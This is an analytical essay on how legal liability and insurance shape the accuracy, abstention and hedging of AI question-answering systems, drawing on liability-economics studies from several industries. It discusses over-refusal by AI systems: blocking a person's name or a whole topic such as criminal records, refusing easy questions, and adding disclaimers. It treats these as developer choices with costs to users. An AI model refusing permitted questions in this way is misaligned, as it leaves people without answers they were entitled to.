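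Better predictions of which answers are right can give users more correct answers without teaching the model new facts. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, left an open model unchanged and trained a separate component to predict which of its answers were right. Compared with a calibrated version of the model's own confidence, this component raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. That is about 26 correct answers per 100 questions instead of 16, with about the same number of wrong ones.

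On a second set of questions, the same component still did worse than declining everything. Moon had similar trouble with an outside threshold. It worked when set using the test questions themselves, but when Moon set it on one collection and applied it to another at 75%, it did worse than the simple "I abstain" instruction. This is a serious limitation for a developer, because users won't keep to the kinds of question the developer used to calibrate the system.

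Yona and colleagues suggest recovering some of the lost answers by giving them with an honest statement of doubt. In the example, suppose that telling users "I'm only about 70% sure" makes them careful enough to cut the expected bill for a false answer from 9 to 2. The threshold then falls to 67%, and the system can give the 25 middle answers again. A disclaimer on every answer wouldn't have this effect, because users couldn't tell which ones to double-check.

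### What checking costs

The previous section's example assumed that checking an answer costs five cents, but some real checks are cheaper. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), each run of a system that checked medical answers against published guidelines cost about 1.7 cents per question. That is little for a paid medical service, but it would take about a fifth of the revenue from an answer that earns eight cents.

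Other studies report the extra computing or time required. *GROUND* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about company data by giving the model the company's own definitions. It processed five times as much text as the model alone and took about 1.3 times as long. Searching can be much slower. The search system in *HALT* (2026) averaged 47 seconds per question, and between 31 and 41 seconds when a checker could end the search early. A lawyer preparing a brief can easily wait that long, but someone looking up a roofer may not. Long texts are even harder to check. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models write misleading news articles and found that checking one with an AI agent cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating it.

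Using more computing doesn't reliably make answers more accurate. On a test of common-sense questions in *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), generating five answers and taking the most common one raised accuracy by 1.88 percentage points but used about five times the computing. Having the model verify its answers by default lowered accuracy by 4.17 points. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), having the model question and revise its own draft took four calls instead of one and did not improve accuracy. Looking up sources only when a check flagged a problem cost about 1.75 times as much as a plain answer. This design is probably more promising for a cheap consumer product, but it again depends on knowing which answers to doubt.

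Checkers also make mistakes. Human auditors of the cardiology system attributed 235 of 606 flagged claims to errors by the checker, and the study also reported 44 cases in which a "correction" did harm. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested tools that look for invented academic references and found that they wrongly flagged between 4% and 70% of genuine ones. When GPT-5.1 could consult databases, it caught 97% of invented references, up from 84%, but it also flagged 48% of genuine ones, up from 41%. A developer that blocks everything its checker flags therefore pays for checks that also block correct answers.

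The most encouraging result comes from legal research. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) asked models which of several summaries matched a case that a court had cited, and sometimes removed the correct one. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong summary on 18.4% of the questions. Demir then accepted its choice only when a second, much cheaper model agreed. Wrong choices fell to 9.4%, correct responses barely changed, and the check added about 1% to the computing cost.

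However, the system now sent 12.7% of the questions to a human even though the correct summary was there, up from 3.0%. A law firm can have someone review those questions, but a free chatbot would probably decline to answer them. When Demir counted a wrong citation as ten times as bad as a needless review, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person, even with a very cheap check available. Wrong citations then fell to about 2% or less.

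### Blocking a name or a topic

A developer can avoid estimating how confident the system is in an answer by blocking a name or topic. A simple filter checks the user's question or the system's draft answer against a list and returns a refusal if it finds a match. Some developers have done this with the names of people who complained.

Matching text takes almost no computing time. The rule-based checker in *VERITYGATE* (2026) typically processed 14 claims in about 9 millionths of a second, while the models in Kim and colleagues' tests took between 1 and 19 seconds to judge one reference. A name filter also needs no training, and the company's lawyers can easily test whether it works.

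Suppose 1,000 people a month ask about the roofer, and the system answers 990 of them correctly. At $0.08 per answer, the developer earns $80 a month from these questions. Checking every answer would cost $50 at the earlier price of five cents each, and might still miss the false conviction. With the roofer's complaint on file, another mistake could lead to a lawsuit costing the developer many thousands of dollars, while blocking the roofer's name would cost at most $80 a month in lost revenue.

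The block replaces 990 correct answers and 10 false ones with 1,000 refusals. Under the abstention rule, this amounts to raising the required confidence to 100% for every question about one name, however easy. The system refuses even people who only want the roofer's phone number or are asking about someone else with the same name. The roofer no longer has to worry about the system repeating the false story, but may lose customers who would have found the business through it. The block also stays until somebody removes it, even if a later model no longer makes the mistake.

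Blocking a whole topic affects many more people. In Demir's tests, one provider's content filter blocked a passage from an ordinary court opinion in a criminal case. That was only one passage out of 5,314, but criminal lawyers work with such material every day. A developer that blocked all questions about criminal records would protect itself from the roofer's claim, but it would also turn away a tenant who wants to know how to correct a false entry in their record.

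## Does it matter whether the developer, the professional user or an insurer pays?

In the examples so far, the developer pays for a false answer. But often a professional reads the answer and acts on it, as when a physician uses an AI system to decide whether to operate. If the system invented the research behind its recommendation and the patient is harmed, the law could make either the developer or the operator, here the physician, pay. An insurer may pay on behalf of either.

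Who pays might not matter, but only if the professional user can tell how accurate the AI system is. A physician who is liable for the system's mistakes should then pay more for one that makes fewer of them, so the developer could profit from accuracy without facing a lawsuit.

### Who checks and who invests

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models a market in which the buyer can't judge the product's quality. An expert, such as a physician, chooses between a safe option (an established drug) and a risky one (an operation). The safe option brings no gain and no harm. The expert gains V from operating, but with probability q the case is a bad one. Operating then does the patient harm H, which is larger than V, and the expert loses d in reputation.

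The AI system recommends for or against operating. With probability p it is reliable and gives the correct recommendation. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay k to check the recommendation, which exposes a hallucination with probability m. The expert knows the technology's baseline reliability but can't see how much the developer has spent improving it.

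If the expert never checks, a harmful operation happens when the case is bad, the system hallucinates and the coin toss lands on operating, so the expected harm is q(1 − p)H/2. Checking reduces it to (1 − m)q(1 − p)H/2.

When the professional user is liable, that user bears the whole loss and checks whenever checking benefits society on balance. But the developer invests nothing beyond the baseline, because it pays no damages and can't charge more for an improvement that buyers can't see.

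A liable developer pays less in damages if its system is more reliable, so it invests until the marginal cost of raising p equals qH/2 if the expert doesn't check, or (1 − m)qH/2 if the expert does. With q = 0.4, H = 100 and m = 0.5, these come to 20 and 10. One more percentage point of reliability therefore saves the developer 0.20 if the expert doesn't check and 0.10 if the expert does. Suppose the first point of improvement costs 0.02, the next 0.04, and so on. The developer then adds ten points if the expert doesn't check and five if the expert does.

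The developer invests less in accuracy when experts are careful because their checks already prevent half of the harm. If better tools raised this share, m, to 0.8, the developer's saving would drop to 0.04 per point of accuracy, and it would add only two points. De Chiara and colleagues show that better checking can reduce accuracy more than is good for society.

Developer liability also gives the expert less reason to check, because the expert now risks only reputation. If V is 20, an expert whose reputational loss would be less than 50 (V/q) follows every recommendation to operate and never checks one.

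### Why the best rule may change as systems improve

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a conditional rule, under which the developer pays if the expert checked the recommendation and the expert pays otherwise. The table applies their formulas to the same example, with V = 20, d = 10 and k = 2. It simplifies by keeping the cost of improvements the same at every baseline, although in their model improvements become harder as the technology advances. Each cell shows the total gain to society after all costs and harm, with the expected harm to patients in brackets.

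| Baseline reliability | Operator pays | Developer pays | Developer pays only if the expert checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.1 (6) | 0 (developer won't sell) | 0.8 (5.5) |
| 50% | 1.9 (5) | 1.4 (8) | 2.5 (4.5) |
| 70% | 5.5 (3) | 6.2 (4) | 6.1 (2.5) |

At 40%, the developer withdraws the system if it is liable. It could raise reliability to 50% at a cost of about 1, but it would still expect to pay 10 in damages because the expert won't check the system. The expert would pay at most 10 for it, which doesn't cover both costs. If the operator is liable, the expert checks the system, so the developer can sell the same crude version.

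When the system's baseline reliability is 50%, developer liability makes it more reliable but leads to more harm than operator liability, because nobody checks the recommendations. At 70%, developer liability does better overall. Patients still suffer slightly more harm, but the expert saves the effort of checking and performs more of the operations that turn out well. Above about 81%, even a liable expert stops checking, and the only remaining difference is that a liable developer invests in reliability. De Chiara and colleagues prove that developer liability always does better than operator liability once the baseline is high enough, so the best rule may change as the technology improves.

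The paper also describes another way developer liability could reduce adoption. An expert with a valuable reputation might avoid the system because they expect to do too little checking. However, the conditions in the proof seem to hold together only if m, a probability, is greater than 1, which is impossible. The result would also be odd, because at any given accuracy, shifting damages to the developer can't make the system less attractive to the expert. The developer's refusal to sell is a more convincing reason for lower adoption.

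The conditional rule looks good in the table only because the example assumes a court can establish whether the expert checked and what the check revealed. If the court can't see the result, an expert with little reputation at stake could discover a hallucination, operate anyway and leave the developer to pay. The rule can also cause too much checking. In the example, the expert keeps checking until reliability reaches about 93%, rather than stopping at 81%. Beyond 93%, the expert stops checking and becomes liable, so the developer again has no reason to invest.

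Checking is most clearly wasteful for low-risk activities, where the expert would follow a favorable recommendation whatever the check revealed. The expert may then check only to shift liability to the developer. A poor check serves this purpose better because it is less likely to reveal a hallucination, which would leave the expert liable.

The case for developer liability depends on buyers being unable to see how accurate a system is. If they could, operator liability would lead to the right amount of both checking and investment, because the developer could charge for every improvement. Public tests like those of Kalai and colleagues give buyers some information about accuracy, but a physician needs to know how often a system is wrong about patients like their own. The model also assumes that the AI system always makes a recommendation and never abstains, so a liable developer can only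 improve the system, sell it as it is, or keep it off the market.

### Passing the cost on to business customers

Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The agencies bear the cost of these mistakes and will pay more for a safer model, which gives the provider a reason to invest in safety even if nobody can sue it. But it may invest too little, because it has to bargain over its fees and receives only part of the benefit.

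Tsoy then makes the provider liable as well. In this version, the incentive to invest in safety is proportional to

(1 − a − a′ − w)(b + b′).

Here 1 is the most any customer would pay for the agencies' product, and w is the cost of running the model. The agencies' other costs are a, which more safety training can't reduce, and b, which it can. The provider's new liability adds a′ and b′ to these.

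Liability directly strengthens the provider's incentive to invest in safety, because the provider gains more from preventing accidents. It also weakens that incentive indirectly, because everybody earns less and sells less, and a smaller business justifies less safety spending. The incentive is proportional to the gain from preventing accidents multiplied by the size of the business. Suppose liability raises that gain by 50%. If it also shrinks the business by 10%, the incentive grows by 35%, but if it shrinks the business by 40%, the incentive falls by 10%. Liability therefore tends to improve safety when the provider can fix the errors it is liable for, and otherwise mostly makes the business smaller.

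If the law merely moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, safety spending and profits stay the same. The provider raises its access fees to cover the damages, and the agencies pay the higher fees with the money they save on lawsuits.

This is very different from what De Chiara and colleagues found, mainly because Tsoy's agencies know how much the provider has invested and can bargain accordingly. An airline that tests several models before signing a contract is probably more like Tsoy's agencies, while a physician with a monthly subscription is more like De Chiara and colleagues' expert. Shifting liability to the developer is therefore likely to improve accuracy more when customers are small.

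Tsoy's result provides little evidence about whether users get more correct answers. Tsoy counts refusing to give unqualified advice as a safety improvement and assumes that more safety spending never makes the system less useful. A travel chatbot that refused every question about cancellations could therefore count as very safe.

### Indemnities to business customers

Developers and their customers can also move liability by contract, using an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's legal losses. De Chiara and colleagues point to Microsoft, which in 2023 promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over material its AI software generated. They suggest that such a promise makes customers more willing to use the software and commits Microsoft to investing more in preventing infringement, since it would bear the cost.

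An indemnity for false statements could do the same for accuracy. In the earlier example, it would give the developer a reason to add up to ten points of reliability where it had previously added none. But it would also weaken the physician's reason to check. The contract could cover only physicians who had checked, though the two sides might then argue about whether they had.

Microsoft's promise concerned copyright, however, and some sellers of AI advice instead use their contracts to avoid liability. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2026) report in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* that providers of AI legal services often include broad liability waivers in their terms and describe their products as "legal information" or "self-help" tools. De Chiara and colleagues note that some laws, including the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, restrict contract terms that limit a company's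 product liability.

None of these contracts binds the roofer, who signed nothing. If a business customer's chatbot repeats the false story about fraud, the roofer can still sue that business. An indemnity only determines whether the business can then recover any damages it pays from the developer.

### Firms that can't pay

An indemnity or a damages award is worth little if the company that owes it has no money. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it doesn't own enough to pay for the harm it might cause. Such a firm has no financial reason to worry about damages beyond its assets, because it can't lose more than it owns.

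A hypothetical startup has $2 million in assets and an AI system with a 1% chance each year of making a systematic error that does $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the startup expects to lose only $20,000 because it can't lose more than its assets. If a $100,000 safety check would remove the risk, a large developer would pay for it, but the startup wouldn't.

Amir and colleagues think this problem is acute in AI legal services, where companies with limited funds can serve thousands of users at low cost. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks it matters only in large catastrophes for firms with considerable assets. A major AI developer can easily pay damages for one bad medical answer or for defaming one roofer, while it remains solvent.

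Trout cites an argument by the economist T. Randolph Beard that firms with few assets might sometimes be too careful. A firm facing bankruptcy spends money on care that would otherwise go to victims, so care is effectively cheaper for it. But this applies only to care that makes an accident less likely, and it matters less when accidents are rare.

Small and large developers may also withdraw different features. Suppose the risky feature earns $80,000 a year before checking or damages. A large developer would have to spend $100,000 on the check or expect to pay $500,000 in damages, so it drops the feature. The startup keeps it, skips the check and expects to make $60,000. Users who can no longer ask the large developer's system may turn to the startup, which is less careful and can't compensate them. If so, counting the features that large developers withdraw would overstate how much liability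 reduces risk.

De Chiara and colleagues assume in their model that both the expert and the developer can pay in full. They acknowledge that if either couldn't, the best rule would change and regulation before any harm occurs might be necessary. They also cite a 2005 model by Hay and Spier, in which making a manufacturer liable for whatever part of the harm the user can't pay can be desirable. Under such a rule for AI, a victim could collect first from a small clinic and then collect the rest from the developer of the system it used.

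### How insurance can reward accuracy or make it pointless

Insurance can ensure that victims receive their money, but its effect on accuracy depends on how the insurer sets the premium. For example, a solvent developer might expect to pay $1 million a year in damages and could halve this by spending $300,000 on checking answers.

- **Without insurance**, checking saves it $500,000 in damages, so it checks.
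- **With full insurance at a fixed premium**, the insurer gets the whole saving, so the developer stops checking. Economists call this weaker incentive to take care moral hazard.
- **If the premium depends on measured accuracy**, checking can lower it by up to $500,000, and the developer checks again.
- **If the developer pays part of each claim itself**, the size of that part matters. At 40%, checking saves it only $200,000, which isn't enough. At 70%, it saves $350,000.

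Amir and colleagues propose insurance of this kind for AI legal services. Premiums and deductibles would depend on performance, insurers would monitor the systems continuously, and users would receive compensation through a set procedure instead of a lawsuit. The proposal works only if insurers can measure accuracy well enough to price it.

Insurance can also give a judgment-proof firm a reason to be careful, because the premium makes it pay for the expected harm in advance. An insurer covering the full $50 million risk would charge the startup roughly $500,000 a year, so the $100,000 check would save the startup money if it removed most of the premium. The startup wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily, so the law would have to require it. Compulsory insurance could also lead the startup to withdraw its feature. If the feature earned $150,000 a year, the startup could afford the check and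 stay in business, but at $80,000 it would have to close.

Trout concludes that insurance can reduce harm despite moral hazard, but only when something else, such as overconfidence or an inability to pay full damages, already leads firms to take the wrong amount of care. In frontier AI, Trout sees the greatest potential in rare catastrophes that harm outsiders, though even there the government would have to intervene. Trout suggests requiring developers to insure against catastrophic risks through a specialized insurer, ideally one they own jointly, and barring them from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries.

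Trout expects insurers to do much less about product accidents, such as minor harm to a consumer who follows an AI model's faulty advice, because the market pressure that Polinsky and Shavell emphasize leaves less for either insurance or moral hazard to change. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which makes this modest conclusion somewhat more credible, but the conclusion rests mainly on economic theory. It also applies less clearly to the roofer, who isn't a customer.

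Insurers could still help customers by testing products and publishing the results. Trout notes that US car insurers jointly funded a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. If an insurer published reliable error rates for medical AI systems, physicians could pay more for the accurate ones. That would address the problem that stops the developer in De Chiara and colleagues' analysis from investing when the operator is liable, so it would matter less which side the law made liable.

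### What insurers' AI exclusions do

In 2026 many insurers began preparing to exclude AI risks. Ordinary business policies had mostly not mentioned AI, so they covered losses from it by default, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most US general liability insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

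Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three of these exclusions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which normally includes defamation. The third applies to a separate form of cover for products and completed work. If a travel agency's chatbot falsely accused the roofer of fraud and its policy contained either of the first two exclusions, the agency would probably have to pay the damages itself.

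Lyons explains that insurers fear AI because one error can lead to thousands of identical claims, and because they have few past losses on which to base prices. Insurance works best when losses are independent. If a model update causes every travel agency's chatbot to make the same mistake, an insurer that covers many agencies has to pay them all at once.

It isn't yet clear how widely insurers will use the exclusions. A lawyer told Jergler in July that insurers were increasingly filing with state regulators to use them, but that their actual use might not be known until policies came up for renewal. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 exclusion records in force by August, with no state-approved product to replace the lost cover. A month later, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported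 that most insurers still didn't mention AI in their policies, which could lead to disputes over claims. Some companies may also have technology errors-and-omissions policies, which the law firm Fenwick says could cover liability for software errors.

An exclusion can push a company toward either accuracy or withdrawal. The exclusion removes moral hazard, so the solvent developer in the earlier example would again save $500,000 by checking. But the standard wording applies to all generative AI, however accurate, so a travel agency can't regain its cover by choosing a better chatbot. A small agency that one lawsuit could ruin may well switch the chatbot off to avoid the uninsured risk. An agency with almost no assets may keep the chatbot running without insurance, and its victims may collect very little.

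These exclusions probably affect the businesses that use AI more than the largest developers, which can pay ordinary claims themselves. A business that can no longer insure against its chatbot's mistakes has a stronger reason to demand an indemnity from the developer. If enough customers did so, part of the cost would return to the developer, which can make the model more accurate.

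## What happened when liability rose in other industries?

Lawsuits against several US industries multiplied in the 1970s and 1980s, and Congress later shielded some of those industries. Economists have used these changes to study how firms respond to liability. The studies measure research, new products and accidents, not truthfulness, because the firms weren't selling answers. But they can still test the prediction that moderate liability costs make firms more careful and very large ones make them leave the market.

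Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large US manufacturers in the 1980s. Firms with higher expected liability costs innovated more when those costs were low to moderate, but less when they were very high. For the average firm in the sample, liability costs raised the intensity of research and development by 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on production methods, which makes sense if firms feared that courts would find their designs defective.

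This rise and fall matches the earlier example about checking answers, but it comes from comparing different firms, so something other than liability could explain it. For example, a company that invents many unfamiliar products might spend more on both research and liability insurance, even if neither affects the other. A larger research budget also doesn't prove that the products became safer.

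### Why plastics suppliers abandoned implant makers

In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading US maker of artificial jaw joints. Surgeons found that the implants were breaking up and damaging bone, many patients sued, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the plastic. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of it, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from the implants in total. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost the company more than $40 million.

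DuPont responded by refusing to sell materials for any permanent implant. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying them in 1992, during a similar wave of lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others demanded indemnities and proof that the buyer had enough insurance to cover them.

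In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) studied how rising liability affected implants such as heart valves and artificial hips. They compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants because those products had problems of their own. In the paper's 2019 version, implant patenting after 1990 was 36% lower than if it had kept pace with the other devices. A typical narrow category of implant technology produced about one patent a year instead of 1.5. Small and large firms both patented less, and the decline included frequently cited patents, so it wasn't limited to minor ideas.

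Patenting of the plastics themselves did not fall significantly, even at DuPont. Galasso and Luo explain this with a model of a supplier that sells the same material to implant makers and to a much larger market, such as car and textile manufacturers. Suppose the amounts implant makers would pay for a unit are spread evenly between $0 and $1, and production costs nothing. Without liability, the supplier charges them $0.50. If each unit sold for implants brings an expected legal cost of $0.40, it raises the price to $0.70 and sells 40% less to implant makers. If the legal cost exceeds $1, no implant maker would pay enough to cover it, so the supplier stops selling to them. It still has its main market, so it has almost as much reason to invent new plastics as before.

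The jaw and breast implant scandals could also have reduced innovation by frightening patients or implant makers, even if suppliers had kept selling. Galasso and Luo found no clear drop in the number of implant operations, and found that implant patenting by US firms fell relative to patenting by foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. The suppliers' withdrawal is therefore a convincing explanation for much of the decline, though perhaps not all of it.

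In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Within four or five years, implant patenting had recovered to its earlier level relative to other devices. It didn't rise above that level, so the missing inventions were probably lost, not just delayed. It is less certain that the law caused the recovery, because implant makers had also found other suppliers and offered stronger indemnities.

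Galasso and Luo put the value of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but that figure doesn't fully count the injuries some of those devices might have caused, so they can't say whether society lost overall. The suppliers had little reason to weigh the benefit to patients. In an extreme case of an uncaptured benefit, DuPont earned five cents from an implant regardless of its value to the patient.

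### Fewer new devices, but apparently safer ones

DuPont could hardly have made the jaw implants safer, because it didn't design them. Medical device manufacturers can make their products safer, and *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) examines what they do once a major lawsuit is under way. It follows 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020, 16 of which faced large consolidated litigation, with a total of 215,483 individual cases. The study compares a firm's new products in a category, such as one type of artificial hip, before, during and after litigation, and uses categories without litigation to account for general trends.

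In years without active litigation, a firm had a 37% chance of applying to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new medical device in a category that faced lawsuits at some point. During litigation, the chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. Rivals in the same category also introduced fewer devices, but their decline was about half as large. Litigation did not affect the defendants' other products, even closely related ones. The defendants' applications in the litigated category recovered about two years after the lawsuits ended.

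The same firms did not slow their patenting. They were more likely to file safety-related patents while the litigation lasted, and such patents made up a larger share of their total. Devices introduced during the litigation went on to have fewer reported problems, and a smaller share of those problems involved injury or death. Devices introduced afterwards did better still. The firms thus responded in both of the ways that AI developers might respond to liability, working on safer products while bringing fewer new ones to market.

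The evidence on safety is weaker than the evidence on new products. Galasso and Luo didn't know how many patients used each device, so a device could have had fewer reported problems just because fewer people used it. Physicians may also have stopped using devices from the litigated categories on their sickest patients.

Lawsuits aren't random, and a category with serious technical problems might have had fewer new products anyway. Galasso and Luo dealt with this partly by using the fact that, from 1999 to 2019, manufacturers could file some reports of device problems in an FDA database that the public couldn't see. Only the public reports made lawsuits more likely, which gave the researchers variation in litigation that didn't depend only on how troubled a device was. They also used a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that shielded devices approved under the FDA's strictest review from many lawsuits.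 Both methods confirmed the decline in new products. However, when they compared each device only with very similar ones from the same firm, the estimated effect was half as large and only marginally significant.

Part of the delay may come from the legal process. A plaintiff's lawyer may present a redesign as proof that the original was defective, so lawyers advise manufacturers to be cautious about changing a product during litigation. New products stayed scarce until the case ended, in both short and long cases, which suggests that firms were waiting for the end and not just taking time to improve their designs. The average case took about seven years.

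In an earlier study, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced physicians' malpractice liability. Physicians who worry less about being sued probably have less reason to buy devices that prevent injuries. The prospect of liability can thus encourage safer technology, even though litigation delays its release.

### Aircraft that were too old to sue over

Manufacturers of small planes can face claims over aircraft they sold decades ago, and such claims grew rapidly in the 1970s and 1980s. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that the industry's liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and attributes a 90% fall in sales of new planes to this increase. There was also a severe recession in the early 1980s, so liability may not explain the whole fall.

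Pilots kept flying their old planes instead of buying new ones. Nelson and Drews estimate that the aging of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices for factory-made planes also led more people to buy homebuilt ones, which have more accidents, and deadlier ones. If these estimates are right, strict liability made flying more dangerous by keeping newer aircraft out of the market, an effect that a study of new planes alone would have missed.

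In 1994 Congress barred most product liability suits over small aircraft more than 18 years old. The bar immediately applied to about 65% of the fleet. Cessna and Beech, which had stopped making small planes because of liability, soon started again, and Piper returned to the business after a bankruptcy.

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used the law to study pilots and owners. A manufacturer can do very little about the design of a plane it sold 18 years ago, so a sudden change in accidents at that age probably comes from the people who fly and maintain it. The paper's 2008 version used a sample of 20,000 aircraft to compare planes that lost coverage with younger ones that kept it. After accounting for age, model and other differences, it found that losing coverage cut the yearly chance of an accident by about 11%, from 0.74% to 0.66%. A separate comparison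 of planes that turned 18 after 1994 gave almost the same result. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared, as it should if the law caused it. Tabarrok gave the published estimate as 13.6% in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

Owners who could no longer sue flew their planes much less at night and retired more of them. They were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Some of the evidence is thin, because the flying data covered only two years after the law passed and the seat belt data came from planes that had been in accidents.

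The result supports the concern in De Chiara and colleagues' model that users check less when the developer pays. The study doesn't show that manufacturers build safer planes without liability, because it holds their choices fixed. Those choices matter most for an AI developer deciding how much to spend on accuracy.

### Vaccines before and after the 1986 compensation scheme

Vaccine makers don't capture a large part of their product's benefit, since each vaccinated child also protects others. Lawsuits helped drive some of these makers out of the market. Parents blamed the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough for disabilities in their children. Its makers faced nine product liability suits in total between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*.

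By 1986 only two companies still made that vaccine for the US market, and the polio and measles-mumps-rubella vaccines had one maker each (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023, *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?*). The paper also lists rising production costs and a small market as reasons companies left. Manning (1996) estimated that, because of the change in liability, about a million fewer children had been properly immunized by 1985.

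The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 moved most claims out of the ordinary courts. It let injured children receive compensation from a federal fund, financed by a tax on each dose, and protected manufacturers from suits over unavoidable injuries. The U.S. Supreme Court (2011) described this as a bargain in which manufacturers pay for the compensation program in exchange for avoiding expensive litigation.

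One manufacturer, Lederle, cut the price of its combined vaccine from $11.40 a dose in 1986 to $5.41. Buyers also had to pay a $4.56 tax, but the total was still 13% lower. A company representative credited the compensation scheme and the decline in lawsuits, according to the Pink Sheet, a pharmaceutical trade publication. The company had an interest in defending the scheme, but the size of the cut suggests that a large part of the old price had covered legal risk.

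Kim and colleagues tested the Act's effects by comparing four vaccines it covered with others it didn't, using data on 25 types of vaccine from 1980 to 1995. Production of the covered vaccines rose significantly, but the number of clinical trials did not, except where a single company made the vaccine. The researchers also studied vaccines that Medicare, the public health insurance program mainly for older Americans, began to pay for in 1984 and 1993. Medicare coverage increased production by three to six times as much as the liability protection did and led to more clinical trials.

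Only four vaccines were covered, so these estimates could easily reflect something particular to one of them, but they do fit the theory. Protection from lawsuits removed one cost of staying in the market. Medicare's payments let manufacturers collect more of the value of their products, which gave them more reason to invest in better vaccines.

### Tests that protect the physician

Hedging closely resembles defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests or treatments that do little or nothing for the patient, mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied all elderly Medicare patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. During that period, some states passed reforms that directly reduced physicians' liability, which lowered medical spending by 5% to 9% with no substantial effect on deaths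 or complications. If that is right, part of the earlier spending had protected physicians without making patients healthier.

Later work has cast doubt on this result. The Cato Institute's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited* reports that the savings from the 1980s reforms shrink to nearly zero once researchers account for more differences between states. In nine states that capped malpractice damages between 2002 and 2005, hospital spending did not change significantly, but Medicare's spending on physicians' services rose by 4% to 5%. This may be because physicians had been avoiding risky patients and procedures, and took on more of them once the risk of a lawsuit fell. Liability can apparently lead physicians to overtreat some patients and refuse to treat others. These effects push spending in opposite directions, so total spending is a poor measure of either.

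The US military offers a better comparison, because active-duty patients cannot sue over negligent care at a military hospital, while family members treated there can. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used this difference and the closure of some base hospitals, which moved patients into civilian care where they could sue. Immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Frakes and Gruber call the evidence suggestive, and soldiers are younger and healthier than Kessler and McClellan's heart patients. Still, the two studies that find defensive medicine give similar estimates of its size.

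### How well the comparison fits AI

AI developers that sell access to a general-purpose model resemble the plastics suppliers. Galasso and Luo expect suppliers to withdraw when they serve many markets, when their business customers are small enough to go bankrupt, and when nobody can predict the harm well enough to write a good contract. They name AI as a field where this could happen. A developer might earn little from a startup that uses its model to answer questions about medication, and an injured patient would prefer to sue the developer. The developer could ban medical uses in its terms of service and lose almost no revenue. But unlike DuPont, it can make the startup's product safer, because it is partly responsible for the model's errors. Tsoy's analysis suggests that liability is more likely to improve safety when the supplier can do this.

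Hedging also costs much less than defensive medicine. An unnecessary heart scan costs somebody hundreds of dollars, so insurers and hospitals have a reason to object. A disclaimer costs an AI developer practically nothing, so AI systems could hedge far more than physicians practice defensive medicine. But each answer also earns very little, which makes a lawsuit harder to absorb. At the eight cents per answer assumed earlier, a developer would need the revenue from 1.25 million answers to pay for a $100,000 legal defense.

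AI developers can redesign their products much faster than medical device manufacturers. A company that makes artificial hips has to develop a new model and submit it to the FDA, while an AI developer can change a system within days. AI developers also update their systems constantly for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, so a change after a complaint is weaker evidence that the old version was defective. For both reasons, a seven-year pause in new products seems unlikely in AI. Models that anyone can download are an exception because the developer can't recall or correct the copies. Its position is more like that of an aircraft manufacturer whose planes are still flying decades later.

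Most of the historical evidence concerns physical injuries, which can produce thousands of similar claims over one product. The device litigation that Galasso and Luo studied averaged almost 6,000 cases per consolidated proceeding. False medical advice from an AI system might lead to similar mass litigation if many users received the same bad answer. Defamation probably won't, because the roofer's case depends on one false statement about one business, and another victim would have to prove different facts. A developer can also respond to the roofer by blocking a single name, whereas a heart valve maker has no similar way to remove the risk of one lawsuit and keep selling to everyone else.

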